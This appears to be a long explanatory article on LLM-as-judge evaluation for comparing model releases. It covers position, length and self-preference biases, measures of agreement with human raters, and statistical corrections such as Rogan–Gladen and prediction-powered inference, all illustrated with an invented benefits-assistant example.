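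Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict reverses with the order of the answers discards any real preference the judge had. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, as judges. Across the panel, 55.4% of pairs reversed. Simple random error could not produce a rate above 50%, so the order must have had a systematic effect. The remedy for a judge that reverses this often is to use a different one.

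### Length bias

Some judges prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, given pairs of answers with equal content, chose the more elaborate one every time. But the model marked answers down for obvious padding, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance more than length itself. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers matched them with unrelated questions.

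Measurements on recent models differ on how common the problem is. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Neither result is conclusive, because a longer medical answer may contain more of what a doctor needs to know, and a judge that favours elaborate phrasing but penalises padding can show little correlation with raw length. Norman and colleagues also used a single rubric and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

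Xu and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by building answers of known quality. They assembled each answer from true and false statements, then added empty, authoritative-sounding clauses to some, regardless of accuracy. Fifteen judges compared answers from sets of 30, and exactly five answers in each set were fully correct.

The cheap judges had a strong length bias. When the researchers ranked answers by Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts, the top five included only 50% of the correct answers. Adjusting for elaboration raised that to 82%, and five such judges improved by 20 to 32 percentage points. With most of the frontier judges, the most capable models in the test, all five correct answers were in the top five without adjustment.

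The paper's claim that frontier judges lack the bias is slightly too strong. Most still had a small estimated preference for elaboration, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set of answers. Telling true statements from false ones may also be easier than choosing between two reasonable pieces of advice, where style can influence the verdict more.

#### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone cannot separate length bias from quality. They start from a standard model of a judge's choices:

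Pr(judge prefers answer 1) = σ(q₁ − q₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + k)

Here q is an answer's quality, and x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge's bias towards elaboration has strength c, its preference for the first position has strength k, and the function σ turns the total into a probability.

If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount d and lower c by d, the quality difference rises by d(x₁ − x₂) and the bias term falls by the same amount, so the total is unchanged for every pair. When an elaborate answer beats a terse one, the verdicts are therefore equally consistent with a better answer and a fair judge, or with two equally good answers and a biased judge. We can separate the position preference k from quality because the judge sees the same two answers in both orders.

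With real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the judge's preference reflected quality and how much reflected bias.

A "length-corrected" win rate depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. When the assumption is wrong, the correction makes the results worse. On a set of machine-written summaries where people also tended to prefer longer ones, it reduced the share of the best summaries that were found from 52% to 43%.

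The benefits team could test for length bias by shortening some answers, keeping every fact, and seeing which versions the judge picks. The two versions would be equal in quality, so any preference that remains after swapping their order would be bias.

The other way is to get some labels from a trusted source. Xu and colleagues tried a rule that applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each number of labels, although the true rate could be as high as 6%. But with 40 labels, it applied only 59% of helpful corrections.

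Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce length bias, because it doesn't change how long they are. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders, the share of correct answers found stayed at 61%.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers written by its own model. Ansari and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. They took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is two places. Counting how often a judge chooses its own model's answers is a poor measure of bias, because those answers may be better.

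Over 620 questions, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Judge | Average rank from all judges (1 is best) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges ranked its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
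| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen rarely ranked itself above a rival, yet it still ranked itself higher than the other judges did. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so these figures show that the models disagreed, but not which ranking was right.

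The bias persisted when the models' names were hidden, and showing the names weakened it only slightly, by 0.09 places. A familiar style may be enough to cause it. Awuni and colleagues found that each word piece was about twice as predictable to a judge in text from its own family as in text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

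In Awuni and colleagues' test, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in its own model family than from other judges. That figure was averaged over both answer orders, so swapping the order did not remove the effect. If the judge shared a family with the benefits candidate but not with the incumbent, a bias of that size could account for the candidate's entire 6-point lead over an even split.

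Not every study has found this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with a panel of frontier models as judges, found no strong pattern of models favouring their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for answer quality and found no significant family preference in the three families it tested.

However, choosing a more capable judge does not reliably prevent self-preference bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal scores and found that stronger models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and sometimes less fair.

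Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. In the medical test, the bias was about the same with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26). Those judges scored all five criteria together and then gave an overall ranking that didn't have to follow the scores, which may be why the rubric had little effect.

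### Choosing a judge

For a release decision, neither the candidate nor the incumbent should be the judge, although LSEG notes that the same model can write the answers and judge them.

Choosing a judge is harder when both versions come from one family. A judge from that family might favour them equally, so that the bias would largely cancel out, or it might favour the version that writes more like itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, found that LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favour its own successors. Evidence from a single older model is thin, but using a judge from another family is an easy way to avoid this uncertainty.

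Even an outside judge may not be neutral if the developers trained the candidate on text written by the judge's model, because the candidate may have picked up that model's style. The developers should check where their training data came from before they choose a judge.

The judge also has to be good at the task, and general rankings don't predict this well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Norman and colleagues take this as a reason to test a judge on at least two kinds of material. Benefits advice needs correct facts as well as clear writing, so the team should test how well its judge assesses each.

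Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families, which can dilute the bias of any one of them. The choice of members still matters. In Awuni and colleagues' test, switching from a panel that gave each family equal weight to other panels changed 18.5% of the outcomes. A panel with two judges from the candidate's family and one from outside would again expose the comparison to that family's bias.

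Panels do less to reduce biases that their members share. If all the judges favor elaborate answers, a majority vote will too. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues that agreement between models is not the same as agreement with people, and the panel of Awuni and colleagues illustrates this. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched them only 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. Those were older models, and a stronger panel might do better, but each extra judge adds 4,600 verdicts to pay for. One well-tested outside judge is a reasonable start, with a second from a different family to show whether the result depends on the first.

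### Pairwise judging and separate scoring

The judge can instead score each answer by itself, for example from 0 to 5. Scores can hide differences that a direct comparison shows. In Ansari and colleagues' test, the weakest model earned about 66% of the available points, although it came near the bottom of most rankings.

Judges also use scales differently. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above almost all their rivals. Changing the judge can therefore change the scores even if the answers stay the same. Scoring one answer at a time does not fully remove order effects, because the order in which the possible scores are listed can still affect the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) checks for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

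A more serious weakness of pairwise judging, for an assistant that people rely on, is that a win rate shows neither how large a difference is nor whether either answer is acceptable. The benefits candidate could win 1,120 comparisons with slightly clearer wording and lose 880 by giving the wrong deadline, and its win rate would still be 56.0%. If both versions gave the wrong deadline, the judge could still record a win for the more polished answer.

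Asking the judge whether an answer is slightly or much better shows roughly how far apart the two answers are, but not whether either is acceptable. The developers need a separate check for that, such as whether a claimant who followed the answer could lose money or miss a deadline. The judge should check one answer at a time, so that a poor answer doesn't pass because it sits beside a worse one. The developers can also use the results to count negative flips (cases where the old model's answer passes and the new model's fails) on advice questions.

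## Measuring agreement between the judge and people

In the invented comparison, the judge preferred the benefits candidate in 56% of the 2,000 pairs where it picked a winner. To find out how far they can trust that figure, the developers take 200 of those pairs at random and ask benefits advisers which answer is better, with no ties allowed. The table shows the invented results.

| | Judge prefers candidate | Judge prefers incumbent | Total |
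|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer candidate | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| People prefer incumbent | 32 | 72 | 104 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is how often the judge and the advisers pick the same answer. Here they agree on 152 of 200 pairs (80 + 72), or 76%. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time, so only part of the 76% reflects skill.

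*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The advisers preferred the candidate in 48% of the pairs and the judge in 56%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pick the candidate in 0.48 × 0.56 = 26.9% of pairs, and both would pick the incumbent in 0.52 × 0.44 = 22.9%. Together that makes 49.8% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

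κ = (0.760 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Many papers describe kappas with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The labels are conventions and don't account for how much harm a wrong verdict would do. They can also make a kappa seem more precise than it is. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.40 to 0.64, so the agreement could be moderate or substantial.

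*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to more than two raters, and it still works when each rater has labelled only some of the items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale from 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and two possible verdicts, alpha is almost the same as kappa, and here it is also 0.52. It becomes useful if five advisers share out the 200 pairs and the developers want one figure for how well the advisers agree.

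### The direction of the errors

The judge and the advisers disagree on 48 pairs. The judge favours the candidate in 32 of these and the incumbent in 16. If its errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the judge probably leans towards the candidate.

Two further measures show that the judge leans toward the candidate. *Sensitivity* is how often the judge picks the candidate when people do, which is 80 out of 96 pairs, or 83%. *Specificity* is how often it picks the incumbent when people do, which is 72 out of 104 pairs, or 69%. The judge therefore picks the candidate in 31% of the pairs where people picked the incumbent, but picks the incumbent in only 17% of the pairs where people picked the candidate.

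Raw agreement and kappa don't show which model the judge favours. If we swap the 16 and the 32, so that the judge favours the incumbent, raw agreement is still 76%, chance agreement 49.8% and kappa 0.52. With 24 errors in each direction, kappa is again 0.52. A developer who reports only raw agreement and kappa can't tell whether the judge is inflating the candidate's win rate.

Correlation, which researchers often use when a judge gives scores, has a similar weakness. It measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, so it can be high even when the scores themselves differ. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with their scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

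### When one verdict dominates

Kappa also depends on how often each version wins. Suppose the advisers prefer a later candidate in 180 of 200 pairs, and the judge is as good as before at recognising which answer people prefer. The table compares the two invented samples.

| | First sample | One-sided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer candidate | 80 | 150 |
| People prefer candidate, judge prefers incumbent | 16 | 30 |
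| People prefer incumbent, judge prefers candidate | 32 | 6 |
| Both prefer incumbent | 72 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 49.8% | 72.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 83% |
| Specificity | 69% | 70% |

Agreement is higher and kappa is lower on the one-sided sample, although the judge is no better or worse. Kappa falls because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both raters usually choose the candidate. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. A program that always answered "candidate" would agree with the advisers on 90% of the one-sided sample, more than the judge does, but its kappa would be zero.

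Kappas from two releases are therefore hard to compare unless the human verdicts split in a similar way. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady as the split changes, but one of them may be estimated from very few pairs. In the one-sided sample, the advisers preferred the incumbent only 20 times, so the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 48% to 85%.

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged comparisons from LMArena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. In the 5,360 comparisons that involved an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, the judge agreed with people 72% of the time. But people preferred the older model in 76% of them, so always choosing it would have matched people more often. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's was only 0.18. With two possible verdicts, kappa can't be higher than the correlation,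 so it was at most 0.18.

### Ties

The 76% figure leaves out ties. The sample excludes the 300 of the 2,300 pairs on which the judge called a tie or reversed its verdict, and the advisers had to choose a winner even when they saw no real difference.

Suppose the raters had been allowed to declare ties and had done so on 40 of the 200 pairs. Suppose also that their forced choices on those 40 pairs had matched the judge's 20 times, the number expected by chance. Dropping the 40 pairs leaves 132 matches out of 160, or 82.5%. Counting each tie as a disagreement, because the judge did pick a winner, gives 132 out of 200, or 66%. With forced choices, agreement on the same answers was 76%.

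Published agreement figures often exclude ties. Xu and Sun dropped them, which reduced about 55,000 LMArena comparisons to 39,716, and told their judge to answer only "A" or "B". They therefore did not test whether it could recognise that two answers were equally good. As with the win rate, the safest course is to publish the full table of verdicts, including the pairs that the judge or the people called equal.

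### Independent labels

The advisers should not know which version wrote each answer, what the judge decided, or what other advisers chose. Advisers who have just read the judge's verdict and its two-sentence explanation will sometimes agree with it out of deference.

Raters can agree much more once they see one another's scores. Researchers often test LLM judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) recounts that three experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting real mistakes and some from conformity, and alpha can't separate the two.

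It makes sense to collect independent labels first, calculate agreement from them, and then let the advisers discuss their disagreements. The discussion can reveal a misread deadline or an ambiguous instruction. The developers should keep the labels from before and after the discussion, because only the first set shows how often people agree when they work alone.

### Agreement between people

Whether 76% is good depends on how often two advisers would agree with each other. If they would agree on 78% of the pairs, the judge agrees with an adviser almost as often as another adviser would. If they would agree on 95%, the judge is missing things that advisers see. To find out, the developers need at least two advisers to label some of the same pairs.

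The comparison also has to be fair. A panel's average opinion is less erratic than one person's, so a judge may agree with a panel more often than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better than either of them. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which tests LLM judges on 70 research proposals, avoids this problem by comparing each judge with a human panel and then comparing individual reviewers with the same panel.

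LLM judges can match people when the task is narrow. Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA had 54 LLM judges score 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three experts scored the same answers, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80. Twenty-seven judges reached the paper's top tier. Of these, 23 had a kappa with the experts within one standard deviation of the experts' own average, and the other four were above that range. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.813. Han and colleagues warn that unusually high consistency might mean either that a judge is more reliable or that it oversimplifies difficult cases.

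This task suited both the LLM judges and the human experts. The raters had a reference answer and only three scores to choose from, and the experts had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could start. The task is similar to checking an appeal deadline against the official rule. It is less like choosing between two reasonable pieces of advice, and the judges in this test never compared two answers.

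Agreement is usually lower for open-ended comparisons. Across the 39,716 LMArena comparisons without ties, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. If answers A and B each won about half the time, that is a kappa of about 0.37. Each comparison has only one human verdict, so the data can't show how often a second person would have disagreed with the first.

#### A task with no reference answer

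Judges do worse still on research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance and the other models' scores were not.

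Strong general ability does not seem enough for this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human agreement figure also needs careful interpretation. Each label came from one researcher who reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues compared that preference with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first, leaving out ties. On many pairs, no single other researcher had scored both proposals, so the comparison used one score from each of two people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

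The 77% applies to pairs in which at least one expert saw a clear winner. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion by itself did little to help, as agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. It rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

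Time may have been a factor, since the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to give a considered opinion.

A benefits team can expect agreement to fall between these cases. It can give its judge the official rule, as the NVIDIA test gave a reference answer, but in many pairs the two answers will differ only in what they tell the claimant beyond that rule.

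### The argument for replacing people

Good agreement between the judge and people justifies replacing human labels with the judge's only if several assumptions hold. Each of them can fail even when the agreement figure is correct.

#### The choice of people

A judge that agrees with one group of people may not agree with another. The three experts had rated the SummEval summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and so had five crowdworkers recruited online. Narayanan compared the scores of one judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with each group's average ratings. Across the four qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

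Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. A better judge would not have helped either, since moving from a 0.5-billion-parameter judge to the 32-billion one raised the average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with crowdworkers close to zero. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings.

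The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the 16 systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which news article was being summarized. However closely the crowdworkers agreed with each other, their ratings could not have helped someone compare two systems.

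This result comes from one data set and one family of judges, and its cause is unclear because the experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's scores. Still, both groups would have passed the usual check on human labels, whether the raters agree with one another. Narayanan suggests also checking whether the ratings distinguish between the systems at all.

The developers of the benefits assistant can compare the judge's ratings with those of advisers or claimants. Advisers can spot a wrong deadline, and claimants can say whether they understood what to do next. The developers should report the judge's agreement with each group separately and say which figure the release decision depends on.

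#### The quality that each side judges

Even the right people may be rating something different from what the LLM judge rates. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from the social sciences, where a measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it captures what the researcher meant to measure. Most tests of LLM judges try to show validity by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. That works only if the human ratings are valid and if the judge is rating the same thing as the people.

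They found that researchers had often given the judge a different task from the one the human raters did. SummEval's human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries at once, and were told to consider whether each sentence was well written and grammatical. Three later papers compared their judges' results with these ratings but changed the task. One used a three-point scale that also covered spelling and word choice. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a word for a speech problem. The third had its judge choose the more fluent of two summaries, without defining fluency.

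Giving the judge and the people the same instructions helps, but the judge may not follow them. In the test on research proposals, the rubric told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had still driven 42% of their predictions. Removing the question from the judge's input improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

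An LLM judge comparing answers about benefits could make the same mistake. If a claimant asks only about housing support, the judge may prefer the answer that covers only that, while an adviser prefers the one that also mentions a disability benefit the claimant hasn't claimed. Reading the 48 disagreements would show whether this happens often.

#### Consistency and accuracy

Some developers check only that the judge repeats its own verdicts, which costs far less than hiring advisers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the judges' scores.

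| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Of the two, Llama was more consistent but less accurate. Its scores were far too high in the same way every time, so repeating the test would never have exposed the problem. Disagreement among people can't explain the result, because the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.967.

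Stronger judges would probably do better. The answers also came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so we can learn little from them about the close pairs in a real release comparison. But even when a judge repeats its verdicts, we have to check them against people's.

#### The next candidate

An agreement figure describes only the answers that people judged. If the benefits team measures agreement for this release and then relies on the judge alone for the next, the team is assuming that the judge will be as accurate on the next version's answers, which the advisers haven't checked.

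How often the judge agrees with people varies with the prompt and the answers. Xu and Sun trained simple classifiers to predict from the prompt and the two answers whether GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, would agree with people. They estimated a model's win rate more accurately when they used only the verdicts where the classifier predicted agreement than when they used all of them.

A new candidate can change the mix in several ways. It might write longer answers, which some judges favour, or be so similar to the incumbent that the two answers in most pairs are hard to tell apart. Its developers may also have revised it after seeing which answers this judge preferred, which could make its answers suit the judge better than they suit claimants. Specificity could then fall well below 69% even if the judge and its instructions stayed the same. The most direct way to check is to take a fresh random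 sample from each comparison.

### Disagreement among people as a limit

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that people disagree too. When two advisers pick different answers, the judge has to contradict one of them. Requiring 95% agreement would make no sense where advisers agree with each other only 80% of the time. A judge that disagrees with an adviser may also be right.

This is a fair objection to a fixed target such as a kappa of 0.8. But people sometimes disagree because the test's instructions are vague or they read too quickly, and the developers can fix those problems. Low agreement between people can also make a judge look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that a judge's correlation with people's labels can be artificially high when people are very uncertain about those labels. And the objection doesn't apply where people do agree, as Tiwari's nine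 raters did.

#### A formal rule for replacement

The usual measures don't include a threshold for how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule that compares the judge with individual people. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

Suppose three advisers each judge the same 100 pairs. The test leaves out one, adviser A, and treats the other two as the standard. For each pair, it checks whether the judge or adviser A agrees with more of those two. If A does better on 12 pairs, the judge on 10, and they tie on 78, A's advantage is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02.

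The judge is much cheaper than A, so it can win even if A is slightly better. The developers choose an allowance for this, called ε, and the judge wins if A's advantage is significantly smaller than ε. In this example the standard error is about 0.047. With ε set at 0.2, A's advantage is almost four standard errors below ε, so the judge wins. The judge would lose if ε were zero, because it is not significantly better than A.

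The test then leaves out each of the other advisers in turn and corrects for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified if the judge wins against at least half of the advisers, which means two when there are three. They suggest requiring more than half where the stakes are high. They tried six models on ten data sets, with four ways of prompting, and on nine of the data sets at least one model passed with some prompt. That is encouraging, although trying so many combinations gave the models many chances to pass.

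The allowance serves the same purpose as a non-inferiority margin, so the developers should set it before they see the results and keep it small for an assistant whose mistakes cost claimants money.

The original test assumes that every person labels every item, but a benefits team would probably split the work among its advisers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item and replacing one with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panels agree with each other as well as all-human panels do, within a set margin. About 100 items were often enough.

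Both tests score a judge higher for agreeing with the group, even when the whole group is wrong. If all the advisers go by last year's appeal deadline, a judge that correctly follows the current official rule will score lower. The Alternative Annotator Test also does not measure which version benefits from the judge's errors. A judge could match the advisers often enough to pass and still make most of its mistakes in the candidate's favour, so the developers would also need to measure its sensitivity and specificity.

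## Correcting the judge's win rate with human labels

In the invented comparison, the benefits candidate's win rate was 56% according to the judge, but the advisers preferred the candidate in only 48% of the 200 pairs they checked. The developers can use the advisers' verdicts to estimate how much the judge's errors changed the win rate, then subtract that amount.

### Random error and bias

The 95% interval around the judge's 56% win rate, from 53.8% to 58.2%, covers only random error from the choice of prompts. With 20,000 pairs, it would shrink to between about 55.3% and 56.7%. But the judge would be biased towards the candidate on the new prompts too, so the interval would narrow around the wrong win rate.

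The judge's two error rates explain where the 56% comes from. Suppose people would prefer the candidate in 48 of every 100 pairs. The judge's sensitivity is 83%, so it gives the candidate 40 of those 48. Its specificity is 69%, so it also gives the candidate 16 of the 52 pairs in which people prefer the incumbent, and 40 + 16 = 56. If p is the judge's win rate and θ is the win rate people would give, then on average:

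p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In this equation, the judge's bias depends on the true win rate but not on the number of prompts, so adding prompts can't remove it. If people preferred the candidate in 80% of pairs, this judge would report a win rate of only about 73%. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true win rate is about 65%, so it overstates win rates below that level and understates those above it.

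Real judges can be wrong in the same way. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 414 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). People had preferred Claude in 49.6% of them. In all 1,000 random splits of the data, the uncorrected 90% interval missed that figure. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the interval nearly always contained it, because that judge's errors happened to cancel out. Someone with only the judges' verdicts could not have told which judge's estimate was accurate.

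A judge's raw win rate can mislead even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with various biases and counted how often a standard test reported a difference where there was none. These false alarms should occur 5% of the time, but with one simulated judge whose Cohen's kappa was 0.81, they occurred about 37% of the time. When the judges scored answers on a rating scale, false alarms were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias looks statistically significant.

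### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening, where doctors want to know how many people have a disease but have only the results of an imperfect test. It solves the equation above for θ. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by the first bracket gives the corrected win rate:

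θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the benefits candidate, the corrected win rate is (0.560 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.692 − 1), or 0.252 / 0.526, which is 48%. This puts the candidate slightly behind the current model, although its uncorrected win rate of 56% had put it ahead.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures, and a J of 0.526 nearly doubles them. The correction also becomes unreliable when one of the error rates comes from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating*, a 2026 test of systems that recommend products and films, had a data set with only three labels for estimating specificity. The paper reports that three of its four corrected rates fell below zero, which is impossible for a share.

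*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the paper's simulations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marked 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and people labelled another 200. At most of the 21 true scores tested, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true score. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

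They then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons to measure the judge's error rates, and checked the corrected win rate against people's votes on the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points.

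Lee and colleagues also report an unusually easy case, in which the judge from their simulations passes 30% of the answers in a very large test set. About 200 human labels are then enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge has 70% specificity, so it would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the interval is cut off there because a score can't be negative. If the judge passed 50% of the answers, the same formula with 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

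### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For a win rate, the estimate is:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate − judge's average error on the spot-check sample

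Each pair counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if the incumbent wins. The judge's error is +1 on the 32 pairs it wrongly gave to the candidate, −1 on the 16 it wrongly gave to the incumbent, and 0 on the other 152. The average error is (32 − 16) / 200, or 8 points. Subtracting that from the judge's 56% win rate again gives 48%.

The two methods agree exactly here because the judge preferred the candidate in 56% of the spot-checked pairs and in 56% of the other 1,800. In a real comparison, those shares would differ slightly, and so would the two estimates.

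The 95% interval for PPI is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / human labels + variance of the judge's verdicts / judge-only labels)

PPI helps most when the judge's errors vary much less than people's verdicts do. In one of the original tests, an image-recognition model predicted which galaxies had spiral arms. To show that more than a fifth of them did, the researchers needed 189 human labels with PPI and 449 without it.

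The benefits judge is much less useful. The variance of its errors is 0.234, only slightly lower than the 0.250 for the advisers' verdicts. Chance variation in the 1,800 judge-only verdicts outweighs this small reduction, so the PPI interval is slightly wider than the one from the advisers' 200 labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

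corrected win rate = people's win rate on the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the sample)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. Suppose the judge preferred the candidate in 60% of the spot-checked pairs and 56% of the others. The spot-check sample would then probably contain too many pairs that suit the candidate, so the candidate's win rate from human labels would be slightly too high. With λ at about 0.5, PPI++ would lower that win rate by about 2 points.

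The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's:

λ = (judge-only labels / all labels) × (covariance of the judge's and people's verdicts / variance of the judge's verdicts)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of verdicts vary together. For the benefits judge, the weight is 0.9 × 0.131 / 0.246, or about 0.48. The table uses the invented figures to compare the methods.

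| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 56% | 53.8% to 58.2% |
| People alone, 200 labels | 48% | 41.1% to 54.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 48% | about 36% to 60% |
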